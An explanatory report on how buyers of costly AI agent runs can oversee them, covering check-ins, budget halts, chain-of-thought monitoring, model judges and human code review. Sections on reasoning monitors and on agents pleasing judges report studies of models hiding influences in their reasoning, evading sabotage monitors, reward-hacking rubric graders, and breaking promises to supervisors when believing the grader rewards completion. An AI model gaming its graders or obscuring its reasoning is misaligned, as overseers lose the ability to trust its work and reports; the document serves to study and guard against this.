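Users of the same product rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. People seem to pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions, so four careful check-ins are likely to catch more problems than hundreds of small approvals.

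Approvals that take only a second or two, or a long series of approvals with no refusals, suggest that the reviewer has stopped reading the requests. The buyer can test this as Anthropic did, by having a colleague insert a fake request that the reviewer should refuse.

### The zeta-function run

In August 2026, a long run succeeded with almost no expert direction. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. After Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked, Sumner told it to try again.

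Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model that each work on part of a job. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Together they ran 2,400 shell commands. Approving each command by hand, at ten seconds each, would have taken almost seven hours.

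In this run, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places all of them. The previous record was 41.6%. Claude did not prove the hypothesis itself, so a buyer who insisted on the original goal of a full proof would have rejected this result.

The work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens. Anthropic gave no price, but its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $40 per million output tokens for those later models. At that rate, the output would cost $1,240, not including input tokens.

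Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its doubts about making progress on such a famous problem. The most valuable intervention was probably paying for a second attempt. After 650 failures, a retry would normally be hard to justify, but the second attempt went much deeper than the first.

It is hard to draw general advice from one success. Anthropic mentions that similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but doesn't say how often encouragement didn't help. Sumner could also supervise without understanding the mathematics because others did so much of the checking. The subagents tested claims against known zeros and proved the result again from scratch, mathematicians studied the paper, and Claude and another member of staff produced a Lean proof. Encouragement makes sense when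 an agent gives up too early and a reliable check will catch its mistakes. If the invoicing agent is using the wrong rounding rule, telling it to keep going only wastes money.

### Progress summaries

A check-in takes less effort if the buyer doesn't have to reconstruct what the agent has been doing. Nielsen recommends "conceptual breadcrumbs", short notes on what the agent has concluded or decided. A message such as "downloaded paper 245" shows only that the agent is busy. A useful note from the invoicing run might be "The old program rounds each line of an invoice before adding up the total, so I'm doing the same." Anyone who knows this is wrong can step in at once.

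Percentages can mislead, because finishing 80 trivial steps out of 100 doesn't make a job 80% done. Nielsen suggests measuring progress by estimated time and giving the finishing time as a range that narrows as the run goes on. The agent should also label partial results, for example as "based on 40% of the sources".

People forget what they asked for, and Nielsen reports losing track of the purpose of a research task after one day of other work. When someone returns to a run, the software should show the following:

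- the original request and any later clarifications
- the main decisions so far, and who made them
- the time and money spent, and an estimate of what remains
- any question that needs an answer, and what the agent will do if nobody replies

The last item matters most when a run lasts many days. If the agent needs an answer on Tuesday and the buyer is away until Friday, it could wait, ask a named colleague, or save its state and take the safest option. In the invoicing run, the agent could leave refunds until last. Nielsen would send an urgent message only when the agent can't continue at all.

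If a good summary cuts the cost of a check-in from $100 to $60, the best number of check-ins rises from four to five, and the total cost of check-ins and wasted work falls from $850 to $675. But the agent writes the summary, and an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake won't report it. The buyer should also ask for evidence, such as the number of orders that currently match and a few invoices that don't match.

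### Automatic halts

Software can watch a run constantly, which helps with problems that don't need judgement. If the invoicing agent got stuck in a loop at 9 p.m. on Friday, it would spend $7,500 by 9 a.m. on Monday unless something stopped it.

Microsoft built a system called TokenOps that gives each run its own budget and checks the amount spent before every model call. A monthly spending cap can trip too late, after the run that overspent has finished. At about 80% of the run's budget, TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer with what it has. If the next call could exceed the budget, it shortens the call or refuses it. At the limit, it halts the run until a person resumes it.

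All the agents in a run have to share one budget. In an early version, two agents each counted only their own spending, so a $2 limit allowed them to spend $4. With 60 subagents, the same mistake would let a run with a $4,000 limit spend $240,000.

Microsoft tested the system in 27 trials. The average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and 26 runs finished within the limit, compared with 18 without controls. These results don't show how many answers were right, and Microsoft points out that a cost cap doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

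Some of these rules would be harmful in an expensive run. Switching to a weaker model $3,200 into a $4,000 budget could ruin a program that is nearly finished. Saving the state and alerting the buyer would be better.

The rule against loops transfers more easily. When an agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, TokenOps adds a correction to the agent's instructions, then halts the run if that doesn't work. This check costs almost nothing, so it can happen at every step, leaving people to look for mistakes that need judgement.

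### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and reading it can reveal a mistake before it costs anything. If the agent writes that the brief doesn't mention refunds and that it will treat them as negative sales, the buyer can correct that assumption before the agent writes the code.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps with monitoring it. In its tests, a second model, the monitor, had to work out something about how the first had done a task, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. This is encouraging for expensive runs, which often produce a lot of reasoning.

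But the same tests showed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning is shorter, often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and is more often almost empty. Most, but not all, of the difference disappears when Astra's reasoning is long. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a reader of the answers had a better chance of noticing the influence.

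Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told models to follow odd rules there, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In one case, Astra was told to think about something other than the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

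Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires. The model should therefore still write down some of its reasoning on the hard parts of a $3,000 job. But the buyer is often looking for something easier, such as an assumption about refunds, which the model can make without writing anything down.

Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning will probably get harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase its control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to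 monitor this way.

Other developers report similar problems. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and used more jargon. Testers found that version 5.2 communicates more clearly, though this may not apply to its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but still considers the model's reasoning legible.

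Davies and Bearman list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, the text must be readable, and it must reflect what the model did. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and catch it better than it could from the actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some of the relevant measurements, but none publishes all, so buyers can't easily compare models. Developers also have reasons to keep the raw reasoning private, including the risk that competitors will train on it, so a buyer may see only a summary.

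The 31 million tokens of the zeta-function run come to about 23 million words, which would take more than 1,500 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the buyer has to pick out a few important decisions and compare the reasoning around them with what the agent did. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that saw actions caught far more sabotage than those that saw only reasoning, and Astra almost never got past a highly sensitive monitor that saw both. If the agent states a bad assumption, the buyer should step in, but if it states none, the buyer still needs to check the code and test results.

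## Using cheap model judges to decide what people review

Some of what the invoicing buyer wants, such as readable code and clear error messages, can't be checked exactly and needs a $400 expert review. A proxy checker is a cheap but fallible substitute for that review. It is usually a second language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict or a score. Passing a bad answer is called a false accept, and rejecting a good one is called a false reject.

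### What a pass is worth

In the running example, 40% of answers are good. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It would sort 100 answers like this.

| | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 48 | 7.7% |

A buyer who wanted to save on reviews could keep buying runs until the judge passed one. That would take about two runs and cost $6,250 on average, and the answer would be good 75% of the time. A larger budget can't raise that figure, because every new run faces the same judge with the same odds. If the buyer stops after N runs, the chance of ending up with a good answer is

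0.75 × (1 − 0.52^N).

That is 36% for one run, 55% for two, 64% for three and just under 75% for ten. Ten runs would include at least one good answer 99% of the time, but the judge may well pass a bad one first.

With only one run, the judge lowers the chance of getting a good answer from 40% to 36%, because it sometimes rejects a good answer when there is no other to use. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a larger drop on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Agents solved 32.5% of them in one attempt, but 25.1% after a judge discarded attempts it scored below 0.5. Filtering helped when there were more attempts to choose from. Iyengar's planning method used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

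Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described the ceiling on resampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They took programs that had passed the short test suites of two coding benchmarks and ran them through much longer ones. Many failed, and these false accepts were more common among weaker models' programs, so a weak model can't always catch up with a strong one by trying more often. In the running example, any model that succeeds more than 75% of the time in a single run beats unlimited runs of the 40% model with this judge.

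Stroebl and colleagues also charged a penalty for each bad program that got through. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero, even when computing was free. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

The 75% figure is therefore a best case for later runs. Take the earlier example of a model that has an 80% chance of a good answer on half of all jobs and no chance on the rest. If the judge passes the first run, the answer is good 75% of the time. That falls to 50% if the judge rejects the first run and passes the second, and to 24% if it rejects the first two and passes the third.

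Later work has mostly refined this result. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses how a judge's error rates combine with the generator's chance of producing a good answer. Iyengar's formula also accounts for tasks of different difficulty and for models that fail on the same problems.

Iyengar also found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass a fixed set of tests. On one benchmark, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for an old, weak model to 31% for GPT-4o. This fits the 2024 result, because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. If 70% of a model's answers are good and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 31% of the bad ones, 87% of the answers it passes are good. But anyone who switches to a better model should measure the judge's error rates again.

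Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar took majority votes of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random from a pool of eight. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised the share of right answers that passed from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so taking more votes made those answers more likely to pass. On GPQA, the science exam, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine votes raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

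### What to do with a rejected answer

When a run costs $3,000, a rejected answer is worth reviewing. It has a 7.7% chance of being good, and a good answer costs $8,500 to replace, as worked out earlier. The review is therefore worth 0.077 × $8,500, or about $650, and it costs $400. At $3 a run, a good answer costs about $1,000 to replace, nearly all of it for reviewing time. The review is then worth only about $80, so the buyer should discard the answer.

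The table compares having the expert review every answer with having the expert review only the answers the judge passes. It leaves out the small cost of running the judge.

| Price of a run | Cost of a good answer, reviewing everything | Cost of a good answer, reviewing only passes | Review an answer if its chance of being good is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1,008 | $542 | 74% |
| $300 | $1,750 | $1,367 | 29% |
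| $1,680 | $5,200 | $5,200 | 7.7% |
| $3,000 | $8,500 | $8,867 | 4.7% |

The last column comes from a theorem in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026). Under the best policy, the expert reviews an answer if its chance of being good is above a single break-even value and discards it if the chance is below. That value is the cost of a review divided by the expected total cost of getting a good answer.

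The same judge nearly halves the total cost when each run costs $3, but adds $367 when each run costs $3,000. At $3,000, discarding the answers it rejects would save money only if it passed more than 94% of good answers while still passing only 20% of bad ones.

Reviewing a rejection can be worth more than $650. If a task that fails once tends to fail again, the buyer may not want to pay for another run. Finding a good answer among the rejections is then worth that answer's full value. If that is $20,000, the review is worth about $1,540. A rejected program may also need only a small repair, which nobody will discover without reviewing it.

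### Ranking answers and checking the best

A judge can save reviewing time by deciding the order of review, without discarding any answers. If a buyer in a hurry has bought three runs at once, an expert who reads them in random order needs 1.96 reviews on average to find a good answer or run out of answers. Starting with the answers that the judge passed cuts this to 1.58 and saves about $150, without lowering the chance of finding a good answer.

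Dughmi and colleagues turned ranking into a full search method for a buyer who doesn't know the odds in advance. It works as follows.

1. Generate a small batch of answers and have the judge score each one.
2. Put them in a pool with any earlier answers that nobody has checked, and rank the pool by score.
3. Send the best few to the reliable checker, and stop at the first one that passes.
4. If none passes, remove the ones just checked, increase the budget and start again with a larger batch.

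The method assumes only that an answer with a higher score is never less likely to be good. Under that assumption, its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best possible policy given all the odds in advance. That multiple is far too large for planning a budget, but it is the same for easy and hard tasks, so easy tasks stay comparatively cheap. Dughmi and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee a fixed multiple without some assumption linking scores to quality.

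Actual costs were much closer to the ideal. The method cost about three times as much as a plan chosen with hindsight on 27 competition mathematics problems, and about four times as much on 83 programming problems. It always found a correct answer. The cheapest fixed plan that also always found one cost 2.9 times as much on mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. The perfect success rate is partly due to the researchers leaving out every problem for which none of the sampled answers was correct.

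In these tests a check cost ten times as much as an answer. In the running example an answer costs 7.5 times as much as a check, and at those prices the published procedure would work badly. Following it would mean buying two runs and reviewing both, then spending $24,000 on eight more if both failed. The procedure suits the cheap parts of an expensive job much better, such as choosing among thirty drafts of a plan before an expert reads any of them.

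### Learning when to ask a person

Many judges give a score instead of a simple pass or fail. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the score is an accurate probability that the answer is correct, the best policy is to reject answers below a lower threshold, accept those above an upper one, and refer the rest to a reliable checker. But a judge with accurate probabilities can still be useless. If it gave every answer in the running example a score of 40%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

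Real scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so their algorithm adjusts the thresholds as it runs. Suppose the target is to accept no more than 15% of bad answers. Whenever the reliable checker finds a bad answer, the algorithm raises the upper threshold by 0.85 of a step if the answer scored above it, and lowers it by 0.15 of a step otherwise. These movements balance when 15% of bad answers score above the threshold. The lower threshold works the same way, using good answers.

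The algorithm also sends a random sample of the confident verdicts to the reliable checker. Without these audits, nobody would find out if the judge became too lenient and accepted nearly everything. If the algorithm audits one in ten confident verdicts, it counts each mistake it finds ten times to account for mistakes in the verdicts it didn't audit.

In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, the reliable checker examined a model's proposed digits one at a time. Checking every digit solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle, while relying on the judge alone solved 33.6%. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, 46% fewer than checking every digit. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the judge's scores were less decisive. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy on those problems with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks.

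Kiyani and colleagues guarantee that both error rates stay within a margin of their targets, whatever the questions and however bad the judge. The margin is small only after a great many answers. Its largest term is

√(2 ln(4/δ) / (N × q)),

where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, N is the number of bad answers so far and q is the share of confident verdicts that get an audit. With δ at 5% and q at one in ten, this comes to 94 percentage points after 100 bad answers and 9 points after 10,000. At $3,000 a run, nobody will ever collect 10,000 bad answers. The guarantee could mean something for a stream of small decisions, such as the individual changes that agents make during many long runs.

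One judge may also suit some questions and not others. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extended the method to several judges with different prices. For each answer, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks a judge at random, favouring those that have done well so far.
2. It combines the judge's score with a second signal, the share of other answers to the same question that agree with this one.
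3. It accepts, rejects or refers the answer using that judge's own two thresholds, with occasional random audits.
4. When the reliable checker gives a verdict, it adjusts the judge's thresholds. It then lowers each judge's odds of selection according to its price and, for the judge it used, the size of the error.

The error rates are again guaranteed to within a margin. The algorithm's average loss per answer, which combines errors and judging costs, also approaches that of the best single judge as the number of answers grows.

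Hajihashemi and Shen tested the method on four sets of questions, with two very small models as judges and a 20% target for both kinds of error. It met both targets on every set and sent 15–25% of answers to the reliable checker. Accuracy was 3 to 10 points higher than with the better judge alone. On mathematics, it used the cheaper judge 55% of the time for easy problems and 19% for hard ones.

When the researchers used Kiyani and colleagues' method with one judge at a time, they measured false-accept rates of 26–84% against the 20% target. The judges were poor, giving even wrong mathematics answers an average score of about 0.83. Each stream also had only a few hundred questions, and a buyer with a few dozen past runs is in a worse position.

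### Judging ideas before paying to test them

Discarding a plan before it is run wastes almost nothing, compared with $3,000 for a finished run, so a judge too weak to reject finished work can still be useful for screening plans. Suppose it passes 70% of the plans that would succeed and 40% of those that would fail. If success depends only on the plan and new plans cost almost nothing, running only the plans that pass raises the success rate from 40% to 54% and cuts the cost of a good answer from $8,500 to about $6,300.

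Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, built such judges for machine-learning research, where testing an idea means training a model. The judges read a description of the current program and a proposed change, compare the two on a fixed list of criteria, and predict whether the change will improve the program, make no difference or make it worse. The researchers trained them on about 26,000 previously tested changes. The better judge was right 63% of the time, compared with 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

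They then used the critics to train another model to propose better ideas. Normally, every idea needs a real test to decide the model's reward. Here, the critic judged each idea 16 times. If at least 13 verdicts agreed, they decided the reward. Otherwise, the idea went to a real test. Only 36.3% of ideas needed one, so a budget of 10,000 tests covered 2.75 times as many ideas and about 110 rounds of training instead of 40. With the same number of real tests, models trained this way had average scores of 25.2 and 24.6, compared with 19.6 and 19.3 for models trained on real tests alone.

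The 2.75 figure leaves out the 16 critic verdicts per idea and the thousands of tests needed to train the critics, so it isn't a saving in total computing. Using critics is worthwhile only when tests are expensive and many more are to come. In a separate analysis, the voting rule sent about 70% of the critic's mistakes to a real test, so at the critics' accuracy roughly one idea in ten would still get the wrong reward. Training can tolerate these errors because it averages over thousands of rewards, but someone deciding whether to use a single $3,000 answer can't average them out.

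When the critics only helped choose which of 16 ideas to test, the gain was modest. With 30 tests per task, the average score rose from 38.8 without a critic to 41.5 with the smaller critic.

### Paying more for the judge

Paying $10 instead of $1 to judge a $3,000 run is sometimes sensible, but the extra money often improves the verdict very little.

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had investment bankers check agents' spreadsheets and presentations against 2,464 detailed criteria in 24 tasks. They compared the bankers' verdicts with those of Gandalf, a judge that can open the files and run code on them. They measured accuracy with F1, which is 1 when the judge finds every unmet criterion and raises no false alarms.

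Giving the Gandalf judge fewer criteria at a time raised the cost of judging all 24 tasks from $9.87 to $71.85, but F1 rose only from 0.858 to 0.870. F1 peaked at 0.880 at an intermediate setting that cost $25.72. Changing the underlying model affected F1 more. It was 0.719 with the cheapest model, at $6.16, and 0.883 with GPT-5.4-Mini, at $14.00. The newer GPT-6.1-Sol cost more than GPT-5.4-Mini but scored 0.849. The judge's design also mattered. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf scored 0.892 for $49.46, while another judge, which read text extracted from the files, scored 0.765 for $144.64.

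Gandalf misjudged about 9% of the criteria. With around 100 criteria per task, that is about nine mistakes per task, so an overall verdict that the work meets every requirement would be close to worthless. A list of suspected failures is much more useful. Gandalf was wrong on about 5% of criteria that check whether a stated figure or a required section is present, but on 15–16% of those that involve visual presentation or tracing a value from one file to another. A reviewer with limited time should concentrate on visual presentation and traced values.

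In *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), a small agent proposed several commands at each step of a task, and a judge chose which one to run. Without a judge, the agent completed 50.0% of its tasks. When the same small model was the judge, doubling the proposals from four to eight raised success only from 49.3% to 51.0%. With a much stronger model as the judge, the agent completed 68.0% with eight proposals. The small agent had been proposing good commands, but a judge of its own ability often didn't choose them.

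Comparing the proposals two at a time, rather than showing the judge all eight together, raised success to 54.8%, but the judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per run instead of 600. Asking that judge for a one-word verdict instead of written reasoning cut the total cost by about a fifth and slightly increased success. One-word verdicts lowered success with both a smaller and a larger model, so a buyer would have to test them on the model they plan to use.

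A buyer should therefore try a better model, or a judge that can open the files, before paying for more verdicts from the same judge.

### Agents that learn to please the judge

The examples above use fixed error rates, but these rates can get worse when an agent adapts to the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Bias includes higher scores for long answers, flattery or confident claims. Training for a high score can increase either quality or bias, and once quality becomes hard to improve, the easiest gains may come from bias.

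*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training run on medical questions in which the judge's score and the measure of true quality both rose at first. True quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the judge's score kept rising to 72%. Anyone watching only the judge's score would have thought the extra training was working.

In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some answers earned high marks from a model judge by claiming to be correct. The researchers had a model grade the answers again, telling it to give no credit for these claims and to quote the text that satisfied each requirement. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Asking for quotations costs very little, and the buyer can check them.

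A model may also work out what its judge rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers taught models that the two differed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

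Late in training, the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This belief made much less difference earlier in training, when the figures were 40% and 24%. The models were unreleased, their beliefs about the grader were artificial, and the size of the trend varied between tests, so the 87% figure doesn't estimate how often a commercial agent would break such a promise.

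Højmark and colleagues also show a version of the model adding irrelevant code to its answer because a hidden grading file in its workspace checked for that code. The buyer should therefore keep the judge's instructions where the agent can't read them, but still state every requirement in the brief.

An agent can exploit a judge without intending to. Suppose it can revise and resubmit its work without limit, and each bad version has an independent 20% chance of passing. After ten bad submissions, there is an 89% chance that at least one has passed. It is safer to let the agent use one judge for advice and to keep another, built on a different model, for the finished work.

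### When the judge may decide

The two-threshold policy becomes practical once its thresholds are in dollars. Let h be the cost of a review, V the cost of replacing a good answer, and L the extra cost of finding a mistake once the answer is in use instead of at review.

- **Reject without review** if the chance that the answer is good is below h/V.
- **Accept without review** if the chance that it is bad is below h/L.
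- **Refer it to a person** in all other cases.

For the invoicing run, h/V is $400/$8,500, or 4.7%. If wrong invoices reaching customers would cost an extra $20,000, h/L is 2%. Under this rule, the judge in the running example can't decide any answers on its own, because 7.7% of the answers it rejects are good and 25% of the answers it passes are bad. To accept answers on its own, it would have to pass only about 1.2% of bad answers instead of 20%.

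The buyer also needs evidence for these percentages. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4.7% of rejected answers are good, an expert would have to review 63 of them and find none that are good, which would cost $25,200 in reviews alone. Before the judge could accept answers, the expert would have to review 149 passed answers in a row without finding a bad one. The count has to start again when the buyer changes the model, the judge or the kind of job. Very few buyers of $3,000 runs will ever have such a record, so the judge should only refer whole answers for review, not accept or reject them.

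During the run, the judge has more freedom under the rule. It can freely reject an error message that the agent drafted for a few cents, because replacing a good draft costs almost nothing. If an exact check will catch any mistake within minutes, L is tiny and the judge can accept freely. Once the program is finished, the judge can read it first and give the expert a list of the requirements the program seems to break, with a quotation for each.

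## Reviewing the first result by hand

The invoicing run has finished and produced one program. At the compiler project's price of 20 cents a line, $3,000 buys about 15,000 lines. The program passes the tests, and an expert has $400 of time (three hours and 20 minutes at $120 an hour) to decide whether it is good enough.

A reviewer with ten cheap answers can compare them. If nine programs subtract refunds before tax and the tenth subtracts them after, the reviewer knows to check how refunds are handled. When there is only one program, its treatment of refunds may seem like the only possible one. The reviewer can partly make up for this by having a cheap model write a second version of one risky part, such as the tax module, and running both versions on the same random orders. Any disagreement means at least one version is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, as it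 is between trial runs.

Rejecting the only answer is also expensive, since a good replacement costs $8,500 on average. That is a good reason to keep a flawed program that clears the acceptance bar worked out earlier, but reviewers can easily mistake it for a reason to look less hard for flaws.

Most of the evidence on how well people find mistakes in other people's work comes from code review, in which programmers read a change before it becomes part of a program.

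### How size and speed affect fault-finding

The best-known figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months, ending in 2006. SmartBear, which sold the review software they used, describes the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. The software recorded the lines, hours and faults in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found far fewer faults per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. SmartBear recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. Conley, a programmer who summarized the study, writes that in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer faults per line than average.

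This wasn't an experiment. Nobody knew how many faults the code contained, and developers may have skimmed some large changes because they were simple. Measuring faults per line can also mislead. SmartBear reports that reviewers found about 15 faults an hour, and exceeded that rate only in reviews of under 150 lines. At that rate, someone who reads 200 lines an hour finds 75 faults per thousand lines and someone who reads 600 finds 25, although both find the same number per hour. The faster reader misses more faults in the code they cover, but may find just as many for the same money. An expert with a fixed budget of $400 should therefore worry at least as much about which lines to read as about how fast to read them.

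Kemerer and Paulk had better controls in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who reviewed their own work and kept detailed records. They found that reading speed mattered even after allowing for differences in ability. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the faults in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs, so even slow, careful readers missed a large share.

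Google keeps its code reviews small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change was 24 lines long, had one reviewer, and was fully reviewed in less than four hours. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of comments. Under Google's public guidance, *Small CLs*, 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large, and reviewers may reject a change for its size alone.

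The study describes one company's habits and doesn't measure how many faults reviewers missed. Google introduced review so that programmers would write code others could understand, and finding faults isn't its main purpose. Of the 44 developers who answered a survey about a recent change, only two said the comments had found a bug. Still, a 15,000-line program is about 600 times the size of Google's median change, and a Google reviewer could refuse to read it.

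### How people review agents' code

On GitHub, a programmer or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents and found that maintainers had merged 71%. The rate was 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 43% for GitHub's Copilot. By type of change, it was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for changes meant to make a program faster.

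Estimates of the gap between agents' and people's merge rates vary widely. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that 77% of agents' changes were merged, compared with 83% of people's. In the five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares, the rates were 41% for agents and 80% for people, and nearly all of the agents' changes came from one agent, Devin. LinearB, which sells tools for managing programming teams, analyzed 8.1 million pull requests for *AI in software development* and found that teams merged 33% of AI pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84% of those written without AI.

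A merge rate is a poor measure of the chance that a run's answer is good, because many changes are rejected for reasons other than quality. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests by hand. Nobody had seriously engaged with 38% of them, and another 23% duplicated other work. Only 3% were rejected because a reviewer found the code incorrect, though 17% failed automated builds or tests. Rejected changes also tended to be larger, and one maintainer complained, "This is a LOT to review".

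The evidence on reviewing time conflicts too. LinearB found that agents' pull requests waited 17.6 hours for a review, compared with 3.4 hours for unassisted work, but that reviewers finished them faster once they started. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), another vendor's report, covers 22,000 developers and found that median review time had risen fivefold and that 31% more changes were merged without review. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

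By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers of public GitHub projects merged agents' changes several times faster than people's, with less discussion. The share of merged agent changes that nobody had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human changes.

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. In 40% of agent pull requests, the person who launched the agent was the only one who examined the code. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author. The buyer of a $3,000 run is in the same position, which is a good reason to have somebody else review the result. Reviewers have queues, so the buyer should book the expert's time before launching the run.

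### Patches that pass the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on what human review adds to automatic tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

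The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to this baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some of these didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The newer Claude models' failures were milder than the older ones' and more often involved only code quality.

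These patches were tiny, with the human solutions changing about 17 lines on average. The agents also had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

The 68% also matters to the buyer, because it suggests that experts often disagree about good work. The $8,500 figure for a good answer assumed that the reviewer always recognises one. If the reviewer accepts only 68% of good answers and the buyer throws the rest away, the expected cost rises to $3,400/(0.4 × 0.68), or $12,500. But throwing them away would usually be a mistake. The maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so most of the rejected ones needed only a little more work.

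### Reading 100,000 lines

Reading the 100,000-line C compiler at 400 lines an hour would take 250 hours. If the reviewer is paid $120 an hour, that would cost $30,000, which is 50% more than the $20,000 run that produced the compiler. At Kemerer and Paulk's rate of 200 lines an hour, the review would take 500 hours and cost $60,000, and the reviewer might still miss nearly half of the faults.

Reading the result would also take far longer than the two weeks the agents needed to write it. A reviewer who did two one-hour sessions every working day would need 25 weeks, and one who spent 3.2 hours a week on review, the average for Google developers, would need a year and a half.

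| Program | Price of the run | Cost of reading it at 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler, 100,000 lines | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Invoicing program, 15,000 lines | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| A program the size of gotree, 16,000 lines | $251 | $4,800 |
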